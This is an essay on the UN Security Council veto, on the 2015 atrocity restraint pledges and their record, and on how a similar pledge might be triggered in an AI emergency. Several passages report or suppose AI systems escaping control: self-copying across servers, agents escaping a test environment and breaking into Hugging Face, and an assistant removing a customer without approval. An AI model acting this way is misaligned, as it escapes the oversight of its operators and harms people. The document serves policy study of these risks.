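# Veto restraint for AI emergencies: extending the Security Council's mass-atrocity pledges to catastrophic AI risk

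## The veto, the atrocity pledges and the idea of an AI pledge

The United Nations Charter gives the fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any permanent member can block a substantive decision by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

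A veto restraint pledge is a voluntary political promise not to veto certain kinds of resolution, and it does not change the Charter. Two such pledges have been open for signature since 2015. Both concern atrocity crimes, meaning genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Governments could in principle make the same kind of promise about a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Its wording and its likely signatories would depend a good deal on how the veto works and why the atrocity pledges took their current form.

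### How a resolution passes

Under Article 27 of the Charter, any nine of the Council's fifteen members can decide a procedural question, such as whether to add an item to the agenda. All other decisions need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Since its early years, the Council has not counted a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the Charter's phrase "concurring votes" might suggest otherwise. A permanent member that promises not to veto a draft resolution can therefore abstain instead of voting for it.

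A draft resolution fails if a permanent member vetoes it or if fewer than nine members vote for it. On 4 February 2012, Russia and China vetoed a draft on the war in Syria that the other thirteen members supported, as Jeangène Vilmer (2018) recounts in *The Responsibility Not to Veto*. Seven members can also block a draft without a veto by abstaining or voting no. Jeangène Vilmer thinks this is one reason Russia clings to its veto, since it often struggles to find the six partners it would need, while the three Western permanent members usually find partners more easily. States with the most allies on the Council therefore give up the least by pledging restraint, and a pledge does nothing for a draft that seven members decline to support.

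Permanent members of the Security Council still use the veto. On 1 October 2026 the General Assembly met to discuss the latest one, which China and Russia had cast against a US-backed panel of sanctions experts on Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

These votes matter because Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council give orders. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse (Article 40), order measures short of force (Article 41) or, if it considers those inadequate, authorise military action (Article 42). The measures short of force include cutting economic relations and interrupting rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio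 "and other means of communication", a 1945 phrase that could cover data cables. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 2(7) generally bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has applied the term well beyond cross-border invasions. In 2014 it used the term for the Ebola outbreak in Africa.

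### Why five states have a veto

The veto rule goes back to the Yalta Conference of February 1945, where the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on it before the San Francisco Conference wrote the Charter. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives several reasons for the rule. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every Council member could block action, which led to gridlock, so giving only five states a veto was less restrictive. The League had also faltered without the United States, and the veto was meant to keep the strongest states involved. Those states might also have to send their own soldiers to enforce the Council's decisions. In a joint statement, the great powers wrote that they "could not be expected, in the present condition of the world" to act on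 decisions they had not agreed to.

Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states. The American delegate Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy in front of them.

Another argument for the veto applies with some force to AI. The veto lets the great powers restrain each other, which keeps the Council from setting the UN against one of them. If the Council ordered the shutdown of a data centre in the United States or China over that government's objection, it could start the kind of conflict the veto exists to prevent. Anyone who wants to limit the veto in an AI emergency has to address this argument, which is stronger than the usual defences of the veto.

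In practice the five have used the veto for many other purposes. According to Security Council Report's study, they cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments between the UN's founding and the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. Many protected somebody other than the state that cast them. The United States has most often used its veto to shield Israel, Russia has blocked eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, and in the 1970s and 1980s the three Western members together blocked ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

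Removing the veto would require amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Since any of the five can block an amendment, people who want fewer vetoes have mostly asked them to promise to limit their use of the veto.

### From Kosovo to the pledges of 2015

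The first concrete proposals came out of the Kosovo war. In 1999 NATO intervened there without the Council's authorisation, because Russia, and possibly China, would have vetoed it. That November the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff, which gives the minister strategic advice, wrote memos recommending that the five permanent members consider together how to use the veto responsibly. Jeangène Vilmer, who found these memos in the archives, later worked in the same unit and helped write the French proposal. His is therefore an insider's account, with more detail on French motives than on those of others.

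The planners wanted a political declaration, starting with a joint French and British text. They also thought that either the Council or one of the UN's human rights bodies would first have to establish what kind of crisis it was. London was not convinced, and the joint text never appeared. But from the start, the planners cared less about an agreement among the five permanent members than about making an improper veto more politically damaging for the state that cast it, and about answering those who called the Council obsolete. According to Jeangène Vilmer, France still sees it this way. By that standard, a pledge can be worth something even if Russia never signs, and an AI pledge should be judged the same way.

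Hubert Védrine, then foreign minister, took the idea to the newspaper *Le Monde* in March 2000 and later to the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), an expert panel that Canada had set up after the failures in Rwanda, Srebrenica and Kosovo. The commission's report of December 2001 introduced the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders have a duty to act when a state fails to protect its own people from mass killing. The commissioners also asked the permanent members not to veto military interventions for human protection that otherwise had majority support, unless their own "vital state interests" were involved.

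World leaders adopted the responsibility to protect at the 2005 World Summit, in two paragraphs that provide for case-by-case collective action through the Security Council. The third draft of the summit text included veto restraint, but the final text omitted it because the United States, Russia and China objected.

Five small states (Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland) then sought veto restraint through the General Assembly. Their last draft resolution, in May 2012, would have asked the permanent members to explain every veto and to cast none against action on atrocity crimes. The sponsors withdrew it after the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority and the permanent members lobbied against it. Jeangène Vilmer observes that if the permanent members agree on anything here, it is that only they should discuss their veto.

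France relaunched its own proposal that same year, as the war in Syria was getting worse and it did not want the Assembly to take the lead. In 2013 President François Hollande put the idea to the General Assembly, and his foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, added a mechanism under which the Secretary-General would rule on the nature of the crimes at the request of at least fifty states. Meanwhile, a larger coalition of small and medium-sized states, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group, had taken over the work of the original five. In February 2014 Liechtenstein gave France a copy of the resolution the group was preparing, openly to hurry France along. The two efforts had not merged by the autumn of 2015, so there were two texts.

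### What the signatories promise

Signatories of France and Mexico's one-page *Political statement on the suspension of the veto* hold that the veto should not keep the Council from preventing or ending mass atrocities. They "welcome and support" a French initiative to *propose* a "collective and voluntary agreement" among the permanent members, but no such agreement exists. A permanent member that signs has endorsed the idea of giving up its veto in cases of mass atrocity, together with the other four, but has not yet given up anything. The declaration has no procedure for establishing that atrocities are taking place and no exception for vital interests, although both were in the more detailed draft that France circulated among the five.

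France went further on its own when Hollande told the General Assembly on 28 September 2015 that it would never use its veto where there had been mass atrocities. The French foreign ministry's *UN* (2025) statement on Armenia's signature refers to this commitment. French diplomats soon found his wording too broad and began to speak only of "credible" draft resolutions, a word Hollande had not used.

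They had borrowed the word from the ACT Code of Conduct, whose full text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Liechtenstein* (2015). States that join the Code pledge to support timely and decisive Council action against atrocity crimes and, in particular, "to not vote against a credible draft resolution" meant to end or prevent them. They also invite the Secretary-General to bring such situations to the Council and promise to take his or her assessment into account, though it does not bind them. According to the covering letter, the facts on the ground trigger the Code, once a state that has joined it has assessed the information for itself.

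The Code is also open to every UN member, since nearly every member may one day win an elected seat. ACT Group's *Explanatory Note on the Code of Conduct* (2015) gives as the reason that a response to these crimes needs the support of all Council members. The voting rule supports this reasoning, because even a draft that no permanent member opposes fails without nine votes, and at least four of those must come from elected members.

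The Code includes the word "credible" because the United Kingdom asked for it as a condition of joining. British officials worried about drafts with humanitarian titles but political purposes. As Jeangène Vilmer points out, supporters and opponents of a draft will disagree about whether it is credible, so the word left the United Kingdom free to decide case by case. It then joined the Code but declined to sign the French–Mexican declaration, which some in the French foreign ministry regarded as a betrayal. France also hesitated over the Code, fearing that joining might amount to a unilateral legal act limiting its veto. It was reassured by the vagueness of "credible" and by the lack of any mechanism to trigger the pledge. France joined in exchange for the ACT states' signatures on the French–Mexican declaration.

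So the vaguest parts of the Code are what brought two permanent members into it. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the vagueness is also "the best way to spark endless conflicts of interpretations". He is hardly neutral between the two texts, but he seems right on both points. Whoever drafts an AI pledge would face the same trade-off between attracting permanent members and avoiding disputes over what the pledge means.

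### Who has signed

Support for the ACT Code grew quickly and then levelled off. The Code had 107 supporters by December 2015. The United Kingdom's representative at the launch, Rycroft, said in *The eyes of the world are on the Security Council* that the country was "proud to be a signatory". ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2024) has 130 names, including two observers, the Holy See and the State of Palestine. In March 2026 Security Council Report counted 130 UN members plus the same two observers, so two more members may have joined in the meantime.

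The French–Mexican declaration had 78 signatures when its sponsors presented it on 30 September 2015, about 100 in 2018, and 107 in both March 2025 and March 2026. Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto* (2026) reports that eleven African states signed in May 2026, bringing the total to 118. On 21 September, the French and Mexican foreign ministers announced that the United Kingdom had also signed, eleven years after it first declined. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Joins Call for Limiting UN Security Council Vetoes* (2026) puts the new total at 128, one short of two thirds of the UN's members.

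That threshold is only symbolic, because the declaration is not a draft amendment and would remain non-binding with 129 signatures or with 193. The British signature is more interesting, because France had been the only permanent member to back the declaration. France and the United Kingdom now support both texts, while China, Russia and the United States support neither. But France and the United Kingdom had stopped using the veto a quarter of a century before the pledges existed, so it is hard to tell how much restraint the pledges have produced.

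### The same promise for AI

No government or scholar appears to have published a veto restraint pledge for AI, and neither of the 2015 texts mentions AI. Extending the existing atrocity pledges to AI is therefore, for now, a thought experiment about what states could write.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems contribute to harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. One main form is misuse, where people use an AI system to cause mass harm, for instance by developing a biological weapon or disabling a whole country's power grids and hospitals. The other is loss of control, where a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers they do not run. The term does not cover biased decisions, lost jobs or false news, though these can also do great damage. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023,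 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. The 28 included every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

Catastrophic AI risk is always present to some degree, and nobody would suspend the veto permanently because of it. A pledge would therefore have to apply to AI emergencies, in which an AI system is already causing catastrophic harm or is about to.

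Most AI emergencies would not go to the Security Council. The company that runs the system and the government of the country where it runs would respond first, and if that government is able and willing to act, the Council has little to add. The case is harder when the system runs on servers in several countries, and one of them cannot shut it down, denies that anything is wrong, or is protecting the people who are misusing it. Its neighbours can plead, threaten, or go to the General Assembly, which can only recommend measures. A treaty would help only if that state had joined it. The Council can meet within hours and, without that state's consent, order it to disconnect the machines and order every other state to cut its links with them.

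The Security Council has obvious weaknesses in this role. It has no technical staff of its own who could tell a runaway AI system from an ordinary computer failure, and an order to disconnect servers comes too late if the copies have already spread. Above all, the order needs nine votes and no veto. Suppose the servers are in a country that is not a permanent member but has an ally among the five. That ally may vote no out of loyalty, because its own companies own the servers, or because it suspects that its rivals have invented the emergency to get at them. An AI pledge would be meant to prevent such a veto.

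To write one, governments would have to make four choices, and the 2015 texts settle only some of them.

An AI pledge would need a trigger, the written condition that brings it into force in a particular case. The atrocity pledges could rely on crimes with long-standing definitions in international law, but no such definition exists for an AI emergency. Atrocity crimes also leave victims and witnesses, whereas the most useful moment to act against an AI system may come before it has visibly harmed anyone.

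A certifier must then decide whether the condition has been met. Under the ACT Code each state decides for itself, while the French draft would have left the decision to the Secretary-General. Self-assessment looks weaker in an AI emergency, because a few companies would hold much of the evidence and most governments could not evaluate it even if they had it.

The third choice is which resolutions a signatory must let through. A promise covering every draft with "AI emergency" in its title would invite abuse, which was Britain's worry in 2015. Limiting the promise to "credible" drafts would be a weak safeguard, because the proposed measures could range from a request for information to the bombing of a data centre.

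Finally, the drafters would have to specify the pledge's exemptions. The ICISS commissioners exempted cases involving a permanent member's vital interests, and France kept that exception in the drafts it showed to the other four permanent members. The exception is a serious loophole in an atrocity pledge, though many atrocities would not involve those interests. It may cover most of the cases an AI pledge is meant for, because the companies that build the most capable systems are concentrated in the United States and China, and each government would probably consider an order against its companies a matter of vital interest.

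## What the atrocity pledges have changed since 2015

The atrocity pledges are worth copying for AI only if they have changed how any Council member votes, or might one day. The permanent members have used the veto more often since 2015. Security Council Report counts 47 vetoes on 37 drafts and amendments from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years. The number of blocked texts per year roughly tripled, from 1.2 to 3.7.

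### The voting record

A small part of the rise comes from when the count begins. Russia cast two of the 47 vetoes in July 2015, shortly before either pledge opened for signature. The permanent members also blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade in the Council's history, because the United States dominated and they got on unusually well. But even from 2000 to 2014, they blocked only about 1.3 drafts a year.

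Many of the vetoes cast since the pledges concerned the situations their drafters had in mind. Of Russia's 18 vetoes on Syria, 14 came after the pledges, and China joined in ten of the 18. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council – Veto List*, the United States vetoed six drafts between October 2023 and September 2025 under the agenda item that covers Gaza, and China and Russia vetoed two. Russia blocked two drafts on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and one on Sudan in November 2024. The seven drafts blocked in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

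Permanent members vetoed three more drafts in 2026, none of them mainly about atrocity crimes. On 7 April, China and Russia vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 September, they blocked a panel of sanctions experts on Iran, although Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports eleven votes in favour. On 30 October, Russia alone vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, as Lederer reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on the website of a handbook on Council procedure, counted 265 blocked proposals as of 7 April. The two later drafts bring the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267 texts.

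The table adds up the library's list, three vetoed amendments that the list leaves out, and the vetoes of 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, January 1990 to September 2015 | Vetoes, October 2015 to October 2026 | Supports the 2015 pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 12 | Neither |
| France | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Russia | 13 | 31 | Neither |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | ACT Code since 2015, French–Mexican declaration only since September 2026 |
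| United States | 17 | 11 | Neither |

The library attributes to the United States a 1996 veto on the appointment of a Secretary-General, cast in a private meeting, and the American figure for the earlier period includes it. In all, three states cast 38 vetoes in nearly 26 years and 54 in the next eleven years.

These numbers may make the pledges look less effective than they are, because a veto happens only when a sponsor puts a draft to the vote knowing that it may fail. A sponsor who expects a veto can instead shelve the draft, and then no veto is recorded. If the pledges have made vetoes more embarrassing, sponsors have more reason to force one. Russia's delegate made a similar point to the General Assembly in July 2022, saying that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad. The complaint was self-serving, but there is some truth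 in it. The number of vetoes could rise even while each one does more political damage to the state that casts it.

Some sponsors would rather weaken a draft than provoke a veto. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, write that the sponsors of the Hormuz draft weakened it repeatedly, hoping that Russia and China would abstain. Bahrain, which led the drafting, spent nearly three weeks on it and circulated six versions, according to Kuwait's speech in the transcript of the debate after the veto, *General Assembly* (United Nations, 2026). The drafters even removed the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for permission to use force, but Russia and China both vetoed the resolution.

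### Two clean records

France and the United Kingdom have kept their word, in the sense that neither has vetoed anything since 2015. At the General Assembly's yearly discussion of the veto in April 2024, the British delegate, Young, said that his country had not used its veto since 1989 and remained committed to the ACT Code (United Nations, *General Assembly, Seventy-eighth session, 71st plenary meeting*, 2024).

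France and the United Kingdom last used their vetoes in 1989, almost 26 years before the Code of Conduct existed, so their restraint since 2015 is not evidence that the Code works.

It is also unclear whether France and Britain gave up much when they stopped using the veto in 1989. According to the library's list, France last cast a veto without the United States in February 1976, when it alone blocked a draft on the Comoros. Britain last did so in September 1972, on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Every French or British veto after February 1976 accompanied an American one that would have been enough by itself. So France and Britain stopped only joining American vetoes. When they share the United States' objection to a draft, they can abstain and the American veto will still defeat it.

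China has also often held back its veto, although it has signed none of the pledges. It cast all twelve of its vetoes since 2015 together with Russia, which cast another nineteen alone. Security Council Report notes that China often abstained on those drafts. China would have cast 31 vetoes if it had joined Russia every time, and a pledge can't explain the difference.

A country can also block a resolution by threatening to veto it. In 2003 France threatened to veto a resolution authorising force against Iraq. Jeangène Vilmer recalls that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called the threat "unreasonable". The draft never came to a vote, so no tally of vetoes includes it. Diplomats call this a pocket veto, and a signatory could break the spirit of its pledge this way for years without a veto appearing on its public record.

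### What an effect would look like

Better evidence would be a case in which a signatory let through a resolution that it would otherwise have blocked. The draft would have to concern atrocity crimes, have at least nine votes and face no veto from another permanent member. The signatory would need its own strong reason to want the draft to fail. There would also have to be some sign that the pledge changed its vote, such as a leaked cable, a minister's memoir or a speech after the vote in which the delegate cited the pledge to explain the abstention.

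There seems to be no known case of a pledge preventing a veto. Jeangène Vilmer names none, though he helped write the French proposal and had every reason to mention one. He was writing in 2018, less than three years after the pledges, but Security Council Report's 2026 study names none either. This is weak evidence that the pledges have failed, because they rarely have a veto to prevent. France and the United Kingdom usually want drafts on atrocities to pass, and when they do not, the United States may well block them. A minister might also have privately decided against a veto, leaving no record.

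The cases that come closest to a permanent member giving way under pressure involve states that never signed the pledges. On 20 February 2024 the United States vetoed a draft calling for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. When the Assembly debated that veto on 4 March, the Council's ten elected members gave a joint statement there for the first time. Later in March the Council adopted resolution 2728, which called for a ceasefire during Ramadan, and the United States abstained. The United Arab Emirates' delegate credited the elected members with the resolution's adoption. In November the United States vetoed another Gaza draft.

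Similarly, in 2026 Russia abstained on resolution 2817, on the conflict with Iran. It told the Assembly that it thought the text ignored the causes of the conflict, but that it had abstained because it understood the concern of its partners in the Gulf. Kuwait's delegate said that 136 states had co-sponsored the resolution. Russia then vetoed the Gulf states' next draft, on the Strait of Hormuz.

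The defenders of the pledges are therefore right that political pressure can move a permanent member, at least for one vote. In both cases, though, the pressure seems to have come from states whose goodwill the permanent member wanted. Neither Washington nor Moscow had made a pledge, and each used its veto again when it objected strongly enough to a text.

### A debate after every veto

The General Assembly has meanwhile found a way to put pressure on the permanent members that doesn't require them to sign a pledge. In 2012 the five small states asked for restraint and for an explanation of every veto, but got neither. In 2022 Liechtenstein, one of the five, led a larger group that dropped the request for restraint and sought something close to the explanation.

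On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 by consensus. It requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The rule applies whatever the subject of the blocked draft, so nobody has to decide first whether atrocities are taking place. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.

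The state that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to speak at all. Some delegates think otherwise; in the April 2024 discussion, Colombia's representative described the resolution as obliging permanent members to report to the Assembly. As of Security Council Report's March 2026 study, every state that had cast a veto since then had chosen to speak.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors, which is odd for states with a veto. Security Council Report offers some plausible reasons. Russia had just invaded Ukraine and vetoed a draft resolution about the invasion, so co-sponsoring was an indirect way to criticize Russia. The resolution had little effect on France and the United Kingdom, since they were not casting vetoes, and France joined only shortly before the meeting, after the other 26 members of the European Union. The United States mostly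 used its veto on Israel's behalf, and the Assembly was already debating Israel frequently.

The Assembly held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. Seven followed vetoes by Russia alone, two joint vetoes by Russia and China, and four American vetoes. It held at least three more in 2026, after the vetoes on Hormuz, Iran and Western Sahara. allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* (2026), an article from a Moroccan newspaper, stressed that the Western Sahara debate was about Russia's use of the veto and did not open a new discussion of the territory itself. That debate began on 10 November and ran into a second day, and the Assembly scheduled a third day for 23 November, according to No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el debate* (2026).

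Permanent members now routinely explain their vetoes to the whole UN. Even Russia accepts this. In November 2025 its UN mission called the veto "the cornerstone of the entire UN architecture" but said in the same statement that it was prepared to go on explaining its vetoes, including in the General Assembly.

It is unclear whether having to explain a veto makes a state less willing to cast one. In the six and a half years between the pledges and resolution 76/262, the permanent members blocked 19 drafts and amendments, or about three a year. In the four and a half years since, they have blocked at least 23, or about five a year. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, and nobody can say how many vetoes there would have been without the debates. But any deterrent effect of the debates has been too small to offset those wars.

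The speeches after the Hormuz veto suggest why. Russia and China showed no embarrassment when they addressed the Assembly on 16 April 2026. A ceasefire between the United States and Iran had followed shortly after the vote, and both delegates said their vetoes had helped make it possible. The Russian delegate warned that the draft could have served as cover for attacks on Iran, as he believed a Council resolution had in Libya in 2011. China's delegate said that its vote "stands on the right side of history". A vetoing state with a case to make can use the debate to make it, and speaking first helps.

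Presidents of the Assembly have sounded dissatisfied too. In March 2025, the president urged members to consider how to make the debates more binding, according to Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025). Khalilur Rahman, the president who opened the October 2026 debate on Iran, said the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, Global Issues reported. The Assembly may follow a debate with its own resolution, but it can only make recommendations.

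### The word that states left out

Supporters of restraint have had some success in getting the ACT Code's language into texts backed by a wider group of states. When world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, they endorsed "credible, timely and decisive action" by the Council against atrocity crimes, a phrase that closely follows the Code. They also promised to step up efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including discussions on limiting its scope and use.

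A year later, the supporters tried to go further. On 5 September 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/327, on its own working methods, which calls on all members "to refrain from measures impeding action" to prevent or end atrocity crimes. Many states wanted the text to name the veto, the obvious example of such a measure. A UN diplomat told Security Council Report that the word was left out because some permanent members resisted it. The diplomat did not publicly say which ones, so it is unclear whether the resistance came only from the three that have rejected the pledges.

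Both sides could accept the result because anyone who wants to criticise a veto can cite the sentence, while a permanent member can say that it never agreed to give up its veto. British officials made a similar bargain over the word "credible" in 2015, but they were settling the terms on which they would join. The permanent members that resisted in 2025 kept a word out of a non-binding resolution. Their governments evidently thought that even a mention of the veto in such a text would harm their interests, which modestly supports the idea that words of this kind matter.

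Stronger wording might not have changed any votes, however. The Charter already contains a duty to abstain. Under Article 27(3), a Council member that is a party to a dispute must not vote on resolutions about its peaceful settlement, although the rule does not cover enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Members obeyed it in eight cases between 1946 and 1951. One scholar found sixteen failures to obey it between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. In April 2024, Mexico, Italy and Ukraine were still asking for the rule to be applied. States did not keep to this duty once others stopped insisting on it, even though it was legally binding, and a voluntary pledge is not.

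### Political cost against self-selection

Defenders of the pledges argue that a public promise makes a veto more politically damaging and clarifies what to expect of a responsible permanent member. They do not usually claim that the pledges have already prevented vetoes. There is some evidence for the claim about expectations. In Assembly debates, delegates from Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Peru and Spain, among others, have objected to vetoes in the face of atrocities, and some speakers have cited the two pledges when objecting.

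Defenders also argue that the pledges could matter in a future case. A French or British government may want to use its veto to protect a friendly government accused of atrocities when the United States will not. It would then have to break an explicit promise made by its predecessors, and its own diplomats would point this out before the vote. The voting record cannot yet refute this argument, because the pledges would work like insurance and show no benefit until such a case arises.

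Critics reply that signing a pledge reflects a state's existing habits and does nothing to change them. The two permanent members that joined were those with the least use for the veto, and the three that stayed out have cast every veto since.

Jeangène Vilmer's history supports the critics on the most important point, the pledges' effect on states that have not joined them. In 2012 French planners expected nothing from Russia and China, but thought a joint commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States could put more pressure on them. The three countries never made that commitment. By 2018, he writes, France's failure to win over even its closest allies had reassured Russia and China that the campaign was harmless, and they "feel no pressure" to take it more seriously.

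The critics therefore have the stronger case about the past eleven years. If the pledges had deterred vetoes much, one would expect observers to have traced at least some hesitation by Russia over Syria or the United States over Gaza to the pledges, and nobody has. The insurance argument still holds, but only for the signatories, and only for a kind of vote they have not yet faced.

It would be even harder to show that an AI pledge worked. After eleven years and 42 blocked texts, it is still impossible to say whether the atrocity pledges have changed a single vote, and an AI emergency grave enough for the Council might come once in a generation or never. The pressure that moved the United States in March 2024 took weeks to build. If an AI system were copying itself across borders, the Council might have to vote within hours, long before the Assembly could hold a debate, so embarrassment could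 affect a permanent member's vote only if the member anticipated it.

Drafters could at least make the pledge's effect visible by having each signatory promise to say publicly when it abstains because of the pledge, and to name the objection it is setting aside. Neither of the 2015 texts includes this promise, which is one reason outsiders learn so little from a British or French abstention.

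## Defining the emergency that suspends the veto

The atrocity pledges use definitions from existing treaties. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide, and the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, defines it again along with crimes against humanity and war crimes. Judges have applied these definitions for decades. Speakers at the Security Council have called for a common definition of AI incidents, but states have not yet agreed on one.

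### What the atrocity pledges take from criminal law

In *The French Veto Restraint Proposal*, a speech in Paris in January 2015, Gareth Evans compared the proposed triggers for suspending the veto. France had proposed "a mass crime", a UN panel had preferred "large-scale human rights abuses", and an American task force had preferred "ongoing or imminent mass atrocities". Evans, who had co-chaired the ICISS, wanted to keep to the crimes world leaders had agreed on in 2005, because states had fought hard over the scope of the responsibility to protect. He would have counted only "major" war crimes, since a single person can commit a war crime against a single victim. He also wanted urgency, so his trigger required people to be "experiencing, or at imminent risk of" the crimes.

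An AI pledge could copy his demands for scale and urgency, but it has no list of crimes to apply them to. Such a list would be hard to write, because an AI emergency may be an accident. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at the American company OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as actions "that no human directed".

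A pledge not to veto may be easier to keep when the emergency is an accident, because many vetoes protect an ally from blame and a draft resolution about an accident need not blame anyone. A government that would veto a text accusing its ally of a crime might abstain on an order to disconnect some servers.

The lack of a culprit also makes the facts harder to establish. An AI emergency may start inside a private company, before any government knows of it. A warning of AI disaster would also be harder to believe than a warning of genocide, because earlier genocides began in recognizable ways, while there is no earlier case of a runaway AI system killing thousands of people.

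The existing pledges already cover some uses of AI. If a government uses AI to choose civilians for its army to kill, or an armed group uses it to design a pathogen for use against an ethnic minority, the pledges apply because they cover atrocity crimes regardless of the tool used. They do not cover accidents, since atrocity crimes require intent. They also do not clearly cover a lone terrorist, because under the Rome Statute an attack on civilians is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack that furthers the policy of a state or an organisation. An AI pledge would mainly add accidents, loss of control and misuse by people acting on their own.

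Governments could try to add these cases to the existing pledges, but a similar effort has not yet succeeded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have sought to extend veto restraint to aggression, the use of armed force by one state against another. The Rome Statute defines aggression, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an obvious case, yet the 2015 texts still cover only atrocity crimes. AI emergencies have no such definition, so a separate text looks more promising, and governments could reject it without weakening the atrocity pledges.

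### Harm done

The veto could be suspended once an AI incident has caused a set amount of harm. California's SB 53, which has regulated the most powerful AI models since 1 January 2026, provides possible thresholds. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people", or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

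The European Union sets a much lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a single death counts as a "serious incident", as does "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The duty to report such incidents will apply to high-risk AI systems only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

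Legislators chose these thresholds for companies that report to a regulator, and they are far too low for the Security Council. A single airliner crash can kill more than fifty people. Multiplying California's figures by twenty gives a more suitable draft:

> An AI system has materially contributed to the deaths of more than 1,000 people, or to more than $20 billion in damage.

The multiplier is arbitrary, as any number would be, but delegates would have some hope of agreeing whether a death toll has passed 1,000. They would find it harder to agree whether an AI system "materially contributed", a phrase in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, because investigators might need months to show what the system added to a disaster that also had human causes.

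Drafters should also be careful about copying the American definitions whole, because both exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The same exception appears in the California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53. It respects the division of powers between state and federal government when used in a state law, but in a veto pledge it would exempt only the US government.

The greater problem with suspending the veto only after a thousand deaths is that it may be too late. If an AI system is copying itself from one country to another, there may be little the Council can still do by then.

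### A dangerous event

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to react sooner to AI incidents. They found that SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require confirmed harm before triggering a response, even when the harm would happen where the developer can't see it. For example, a company may learn that thieves have copied its model but not what they do with it.

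Gomez and her colleagues instead borrow from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a state must report even a single case of smallpox. They propose the same treatment for three AI events: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. These would call for an international response even if no one had been hurt.

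They tested their full set of eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three did not qualify for any international response. An autonomous agent that had pursued its own aims qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not qualify for any response. The police can usually deal with a ricin plot, so its exclusion may count in favour of the criteria.

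The shortest version of an event trigger would be:

> An AI system is operating outside its developer's control.

This would cover far too much. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. One could fairly call that a loss of control, but it would not warrant a Security Council meeting. An event trigger therefore needs some test of how bad the consequences could be.

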